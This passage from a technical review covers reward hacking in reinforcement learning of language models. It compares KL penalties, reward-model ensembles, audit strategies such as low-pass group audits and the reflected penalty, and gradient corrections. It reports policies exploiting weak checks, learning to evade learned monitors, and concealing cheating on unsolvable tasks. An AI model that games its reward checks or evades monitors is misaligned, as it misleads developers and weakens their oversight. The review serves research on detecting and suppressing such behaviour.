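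A KL penalty is weakest against rare but very large errors. Suppose β = 0.1 and a response with a starting probability of one in a million has a proxy reward of 2, while all others have 0.6. The policy that maximizes the penalized proxy reward gives that response 55% of the time. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) simulated proxies that occasionally gave extreme scores. With a KL penalty, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences, which are more sensitive to large changes in probability, kept the two rewards more closely aligned.

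### Pessimism and groups of reward models

A pessimistic method lowers the reward wherever the reward model seems uncertain. The usual way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see how much their scores differ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining the scores follow from a single formula:

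pessimistic reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β) over the ensemble)

With a very large β, this is the average score, and with a β close to zero, it is the lowest one. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus variance/(2β). For simplicity, β here is the same as in the KL penalty, though developers can choose the two separately.

Suppose an ensemble gives invented sources an average score of 0.9 and agrees on 0.6 for everything else. With β = 0.05, the result depends on how much the models disagree about invented sources:

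| Standard deviation of the scores | Pessimistic reward | Invented sources after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 79% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 0.17 | 0.61 | 1.2% |

Pessimism therefore works if the models make different mistakes. If none of them was trained on a label for an invented source, they may all extrapolate the same way and give the same wrong score. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, but their members shared some failures. In those experiments, taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the average if the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

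The disagreement is also hard to estimate. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. The shortcut based on the normal distribution can also give far too low a value. If eight models score a response 1.0 and two score it 0.1, the average is 0.82 and the full formula gives 0.18, but the shortcut gives −0.62, which is lower than any model's score. A good but unfamiliar response also loses as much reward as a bad one if the models disagree equally about both.

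In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of small reward models did no better than the latest model alone, and combining all the labels beat both. Ensembles improved when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as combining the labels. Those ensembles used new labels from every round, so the result doesn't show that pessimism can replace labels. Disagreement between reward models is also an unreliable guide to where labels are needed. Christiano and colleagues collected labels for the clips on which their three reward models disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked less well than choosing clips at random.

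## Choosing which outputs get a true label during training

Audits let developers correct a response's reward before the policy learns from it. Developers have to choose which responses to audit and what reward to give a response that fails. Li and colleagues found that they had to get both choices right, because audits achieved little if the penalty was too light or the responses were picked at random.

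### What a failed audit should earn

In one programming environment, a response gets a reward of 3.5 if it passes the weak check and 0.5 if it only compiles. Only responses that pass need an audit, because only they can be reward hacks.

The policy writes 16 responses to each problem. Because GRPO scores each response relative to its group, an undetected hack gains most when few other responses pass:

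| Responses that pass | Advantage of each passing response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.25 |

If a caught hack is the only response in its group that passes, and its reward is corrected to the failure reward of 0.5, all 16 responses have the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. The correction removes the push towards the hack but doesn't create a push away from it, while training still reinforces hacks in the groups that nobody audited.

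Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a reward of

2 × failure reward − pass reward = 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

They call this the reflected penalty, because it is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. When every passing response in the group is a hack, it exactly reverses the advantages. With one hack and 15 failures:

| Reward for the hack | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each failure |
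|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not audited) | +3.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 (failure reward) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −3.75 | +0.25 |

In this group, any reward below 0.5 would have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The size matters when the group also contains correct responses. With two hacks, two correct responses and 12 failures, the reflected penalty gives the hacks an advantage of −1.94 and the correct responses +1.94. Giving the hacks the failure reward instead would change these advantages to −0.37 and +2.56, which still discourages hacks, but only as much as ordinary failures.

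### Ways to spend a limited number of audits

Li and colleagues set the budget at a fixed share of the passing responses, 33% in the programming environment, and compared several ways to spend it:

- Random responses: every passing response has the same chance p of an audit.
- Inverse-propensity audits: the choice is equally random, but dividing the correction by p makes up for the hacks that escape.
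- Random groups: developers audit every passing response to one problem, then move to another problem at random until the budget runs out.
- Low-pass groups: developers also audit whole groups, but start with the problems that the fewest responses pass.
- Group-level correction: developers audit random groups and divide the resulting change in each group's advantages by the chance of an audit.

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first gives each label a larger effect. If a group's only pass is a hack, one label moves its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, a change of 7.5. If a group has eight hacks, eight labels change each hack's advantage by only 1.9. Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves hacks with the lowest total advantage among rules that audit whole groups, choose the groups by pass count alone and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that the average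 benefit of a label does not rise with the pass count. This assumption could fail if most hacks were in groups where nearly every response passes.

Inverse-propensity audits work badly with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the second environment, which uses arithmetic puzzles, the enlarged correction gives a caught hack a reward of −5.94. If a group of eight responses contains four hacks and four failures, and the audits catch one hack, the penalty lowers the group's average so far that the three uncaught hacks get an advantage of +0.59 and the failures get +0.17. Li and colleagues therefore ran their main test of this method without the division. In a run that kept it, hacking levelled off at 19%.

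### Results on programming problems

They started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its responses and trained it for 40 steps, with three runs for each audited method:

| Audits | Hacks in the last ten steps | Strong checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% | 0 |
| Random responses | 46% to 56% | About 2,650 |
| Random groups | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Low-pass groups | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

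All three audit methods used the reflected penalty. Low-pass audits nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps. They also needed about half as many strong checks, because the budget is a share of the passing responses and fewer responses pass once the hacks are gone. Low-pass audits did better partly because they found hacks more often. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of them found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of random-group audits.

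The difference carried over to new problems. Policies trained with random-group audits hacked in 49% to 62% of responses, compared with at most 0.3% for those trained with low-pass audits. A response can attempt the exploit and still solve the problem, and rewarding such a response sustains the behaviour. Late in training, 84% to 95% of responses attempted the exploit under random-group audits, compared with at most 0.4% under low-pass audits.

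Changing only the penalty undid these gains. When the researchers audited the eight lowest-pass groups at each step and gave caught hacks the reflected penalty, 0.04% of late responses were hacks. When they gave caught hacks the failure reward instead, the rate was 46%, no better than the 42% they got by auditing eight random groups. Even when they audited every passing response, between 1% and 21% of late responses were still hacks in three runs with the failure reward.

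The audit budget also had to be large enough. Low-pass audits of 20% of the passing responses kept hacking late in training below 0.3% in two runs, but with audits of 10% it reached 40% and 45%. When too few responses are audited, the corrections no longer outweigh the reinforcement that unaudited hacks receive.

### Unbiased corrections can cost accuracy

In the arithmetic environment, a 3-billion-parameter model combines given numbers to reach a target, and a weak test accepts some answers that solve a different puzzle. The budget was 28% of the passing responses. The first run of each method gave these results over the last ten steps:

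| Audits | Hacks | Correct responses | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
| Low-pass groups | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Inverse-propensity | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Group-level correction | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Group-level correction, favouring low-pass groups | 0.3% | 44.7% | 1,498 |
| Every passing response | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

Random audits can therefore suppress hacking if the correction is large enough. But over three runs, policies trained with low-pass audits had accuracy on held-out puzzles 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points higher than those trained with inverse-propensity audits, and 8.0 to 11.5 points higher than those trained with the group-level correction.

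Both of the less accurate methods are unbiased, meaning their average update equals the update from auditing every passing response. That full audit scored within about two points of low-pass audits on held-out puzzles, so the loss came from the noise that a few large corrections add to each update. Low-pass audits are biased because they leave most high-pass groups uncorrected, but their updates are less noisy. Giving low-pass groups higher audit probabilities recovered most of the loss in one run, but the researchers chose those probabilities using 5,250 earlier strong checks, which the table leaves out.

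On programming problems, the group-level correction did about as well as low-pass audits. This comparison is weak evidence about accuracy, because held-out accuracy on these problems barely changed even when hacking was widespread.

### Predicting whether audits will work

Before a run, developers can estimate whether a planned audit rule would push the policy towards hacks or away from them. Li and colleagues generated responses to about 1,000 prompts with the starting policy, applied each audit rule and added up the advantages that the hacks would receive. If the total was negative, they predicted that hacking would die out. Their predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 runs where they had recorded the prediction in advance.

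In three of the six failures, late hacking was between 2% and 8%, narrowly missing the researchers' predictions of either less than 2% or at least 10%. The other three failures came from tests with a much heavier penalty. In two of these, hacking persisted although the predicted total was slightly negative. The size of the total was an even less reliable guide to late hacking. One adaptive rule produced more negative totals than low-pass auditing but left more late hacking (48% versus 31%).

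The forecast also requires many strong checks, one for every passing response. A single panel of 1,000 prompts took the 5,250 checks mentioned above, while a whole training run with low-pass audits used about 1,400. The researchers did not compare the forecast with a simpler one, such as assuming that a rule will work again if it worked in an earlier run.

There may be a better guide than pass counts to where labels are useful. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting a label where the advantages computed from the true reward differ most from those computed from the proxy. When Li and colleagues applied this criterion to the arithmetic puzzles, it matched the results of low-pass audits while using 648 strong checks instead of 1,403. But they had to know the true labels before choosing which ones to use. The practical version trains two small classifiers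 to predict whether the proxy is wrong on a question and how much a correction would change the advantages. With labels for 20% of the questions, it improved on training without labels in mathematics and logic.

### What a chatbot gains without getting better

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested audits on chatbots, where the true reward is a score instead of a pass or fail. Their true reward is the average score from two reward models of about 8 billion parameters. Their proxies are smaller reward models trained on preferences based on those scores. All scores are on a common scale, whose unit is the standard deviation of scores for the chatbots' outputs before reinforcement learning.

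They use the economic term "rent" for the proxy score minus the true score, and measure

share of proxy gain without real gain = 1 − (gain in true reward / gain in proxy reward)

If the proxy rises by 2 and the true reward by 1, the share is 50%. Without audits, the shares after 600 training steps were 41%, 43%, 61% and 66% for the four combinations of two policies and two proxies. The true reward levelled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty.

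The researchers had matched the two proxies so that each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, yet the proxies led to opposite failures. One test asked about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Another asked ordinary factual questions:

| Policy | Proxy used in training | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
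| Qwen | None | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Neither proxy can verify facts. The Qwen proxy gives higher scores to confident details, and the Llama proxy to signs of diligence, such as an explanation of how to look up the answer. A developer who checked only for invented details would conclude that the Llama proxy had made the chatbots more honest and miss that they had mostly stopped answering.

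Both proxies also overrated answers that agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion. But they gave answers that disagreed with it about the same score, so training did not favour either kind, and the behaviour did not increase. An audit that finds a common error therefore also needs to check whether the proxy scores the error higher than the alternative.

Some labels may be more useful for training the proxy itself. When the researchers sampled 64 responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, 42% of the gain in proxy score came without real improvement for proxies trained on 5,000 preferences, compared with 17% for proxies trained on 80,000.

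### Frequent small penalties and rare large ones

The audit experiments used the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy. An unaudited response earned its proxy score, and an audited response earned

true score − F · max(0, proxy score − true score − τ)

where F sets the size of the penalty and τ is an allowance that 10% of responses exceeded before training. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a response has a proxy score of 2 and a true score of 0.5. It exceeds the allowance by 1. With F = 5 an audit gives it −4.5, and with F = 50 it gives −49.5. If the chance of an audit is 20% in the first case and 2% in the second, the expected penalty is 1 in both.

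A simple economic model of crime predicts that equal expected penalties deter equally. The experiment found otherwise. The win rates come from two other language models, which compared each trained chatbot's responses with those of the same chatbot before reinforcement learning:

| Audits | Penalty F | Audits per run | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 66.6% |
| Random 2% | 50 | About 6,000 | 67.2% |
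| Random 5% | 20 | About 15,000 | 70.9% |
| Random 20% | 5 | About 61,000 | 71.4% |
| Random 5%, true score only | 0 | About 15,000 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 20 | About 25,000 | 73.1% |
| Every response, true score only | 0 | About 307,000 | 75.7% |

On average, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Nearly all of the increase came between audit frequencies of 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% added only half a point.

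Noise probably explains much of the difference. Each step used 512 responses, so a 2% audit rate meant about ten audits per step and, early in training, about one penalty. Because the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, that single penalised response could dominate the update. The lowest advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. A language model in training has no information about the penalty it might face, so gradient variance may be a more useful explanation than the economic idea of deterrence.

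More frequent audits also replace more proxy scores with true ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more frequent penalties. At a 5% audit rate, replacing the scores without adding a penalty produced 1.4 of the 4.3 points gained over no audits. The researchers did not test replacement alone at 20%, where it might explain more of the gain.

The programming results also suggest that a heavy penalty is a poor substitute for more audits. Li and colleagues used low-pass audits on 10% of the passing responses and gave caught hacks a reward of −11.5. The audit rate times the cut in reward was 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, more than the 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for the reflected penalty at a 20% audit rate. Hacking fell for about 15 steps, then rose to 10% by the end of the run and above 40% when training continued. The reflected penalty at 20% kept hacking below 0.3% in the last ten steps. Dividing by the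 standard deviation limits the effect of a heavy penalty, since no response in a group of 16 can have an advantage below −3.75.

### Why targeting helped in only one study

The targeted audits in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used a second proxy from another model family. The program audited a response when the first proxy scored it above the second by more than a fixed threshold. Before training, the researchers set the threshold so that it would select 5% of responses, but the proxies disagreed more as the policy changed, and the audit rate rose to about 8%. Targeted audits had a higher win rate than random audits of 5% of responses, but they also used more true scores. They added 0.26 points to the win rate per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for random audits.

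Li and colleagues found that whether hacking died out or spread depended on which outputs were audited. Several differences between their study and the chatbot experiment could explain the contrast in results. One is the size of the penalty. The chatbot experiment multiplied the penalty by 20 when it audited one response in 20, so its random audits resembled inverse-propensity audits, which also suppressed hacking in the arithmetic environment. The random audits that failed in Li and colleagues' experiments used the same penalty as the low-pass audits, without increasing it to make up for missed hacks.

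The reward structures also differ. With pass-or-fail rewards and division by the standard deviation, a hack's advantage can be 15 times as large in one group as in another, so the choice of which group to label matters a great deal. In the chatbot experiment, lowering one response's score by 1 lowered its advantage by 1, whatever the other responses scored, so a label's value depended mainly on the size of the error it revealed. Low-pass auditing does not require this division, though. Without it, a label is still worth nearly twice as much in a group with one hack as in a group with eight, and low-pass audits suppressed hacking in all three arithmetic runs that left it out.

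The targeting rules also used different information. A pass count shows exactly how strongly training will reinforce a response, whereas disagreement between two proxies only suggests where one of them is wrong. Both proxies learned from the same preferences and neither could verify facts, so they could agree on a response that contained an invented detail, and it would go unaudited.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study tried the other's rule. A continuous score has no pass count, but developers could instead audit the responses with the largest proxy advantages.

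### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, leave the proxy reward unchanged and use audits to change the direction of the policy's update. They first prove that some true labels are necessary. If the weak check accepts both correct responses and hacks, the training record looks the same whichever accepted responses are the correct ones. No method that uses only this record can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without a risk of removing correct responses instead. This applies to methods that keep the policy close to its starting point and to detectors that look for patterns in the weak check's results.

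Their method, projected audit correction, estimates two directions in the space of the policy's parameters. The first, g, raises the rate of passing the weak check fastest. The second, h, raises the rate of hacks fastest. The program estimates h from audited hacks, dividing each one's contribution by its chance of an audit. It then subtracts a multiple of

h − [(g · h)/(g · g)] · g

from the ordinary update. If g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 3), this expression is (0, 3). A small step against it lowers the rate of hacks without changing the rate of passing. If the weak check accepts every correct response, all passes are either correct or hacks, so the lost hacks must turn into correct responses.

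The correction works only if it outweighs the proxy reward's push towards hacks. The main theorem also assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the policy can produce. Partial coverage is enough if the audited hacks point the correction in roughly the right direction, but they may stop doing so as the policy changes.

In the language-model test, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace digits according to a rule. The weak check covered only the end of the answer, and each prompt contained a misleading hint that led to a wrong answer that would pass. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of test responses were correct. Ordinary GRPO raised the pass rate to 99.4% but lowered correctness to 2.2%. With the correction, correctness reached 97.2% when the program audited every passing response and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them, about 72 audits per run.

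Projection made learning faster but did not improve the final result. After five rounds, accuracy was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. Subtracting h alone reached a final accuracy of 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of them.

The method did much worse on Li and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where late hacking was 65% with the projection and 15% without it. The original version made the policy collapse within one step, so they tested an adapted version, with one run per variant. They point out that the method keeps the weak reward, so every update still reinforces hacks before the correction acts. The digit task may have been unusually easy to fix because it had one prominent exploit and the correction was at least as large as the ordinary update.

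Developers can also train an auditor. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to exploit the reward model and a classifier, the auditor, to detect the exploits. The method then freezes the classifier and uses it to reduce suspicious rewards.

### If the strong check makes mistakes

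Low-pass audits and the reflected penalty increase the damage from errors in the strong check. A hack that fools both checks keeps its full reward even after an audit. If it is the only pass in its group, its advantage is +3.75, and this becomes more likely as training removes the other hacks.

The opposite error is also harmful. If the strong check wrongly rejects the only correct response in a group, the reflected penalty changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, while the failure reward would only reduce it to zero. A milder penalty would not help in such a group, because dividing by the standard deviation would scale the advantage back to the same value. Low-pass audits concentrate on problems that few responses pass, where a human expert may also be more likely to make a mistake. Developers with noisy labels could require a second opinion before applying a penalty.

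None of these experiments used a true check that was expensive or known to be unreliable. Li et al. and Moya et al. had programs that could verify every answer. The two large reward models in the chatbot study are themselves proxies for human judgement. Two independent AI judges agreed with them on 85% and 86% of pairs, which is reasonable support, but a policy could still exploit the reward models' errors.

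The models were also small (0.5 to 4 billion parameters), and most runs were short. Li and colleagues did not test whether hacking returns after 40 steps. Continued auditing would require many strong checks, because correct responses also pass the weak check and have to be audited. Their low-pass runs on programming problems used about 34 strong checks per step, so another 1,000 steps at that rate would take about 34,000. A test suite could handle that many, but most panels of experts could not.

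### If the policy adapts to the audits

A policy can learn to avoid a check without knowing about it, because training reinforces whatever escapes the penalty. The chatbot study looked for this by counting responses just below the threshold for targeted audits. Under targeted audits, there were 3.7% more such responses than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference includes zero, and the overall audit rate rose, so any avoidance was small.

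The evidence is stronger when the check is a learned monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model with penalties from monitors that had looked accurate before training, and the model learned to exploit the monitors' systematic errors. Simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Frequent or large penalties suppressed hacking more but also made evasion more likely. The case for frequent audits therefore depends on a true check that the policy cannot easily fool.

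Penalties may also affect easy and hard tasks differently. In a mathematical model from *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), penalties lead to honest work on tasks the system can solve and concealed cheating on tasks it can't. The system honestly reports failure on the unsolvable tasks only if doing so earns a large enough reward. Developers who use low-pass audits should probably consider such a reward, because those audits put the most pressure on hard problems.

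Random selection makes adaptation harder, but it isn't always enough. According to *Blindfold* (2026), earlier theoretical work found that random checks deter an agent only if it cannot learn before acting whether a check will follow. Low-pass audits meet this condition in one sense, since the program chooses the groups after the policy has responded. But the program rarely audits high-pass groups, so hacks can accumulate there. When Li and colleagues used the failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. By then, the eight lowest-pass groups contained no more hacks than random groups.

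The reflected penalty removed hacking before it could spread this way, but a developer would not know that from audits of low-pass groups alone. A few random audits in the high-pass groups would help. If 10% of the passing responses there were hacks, 20 random audits of them would find at least one hack 88% of the time.
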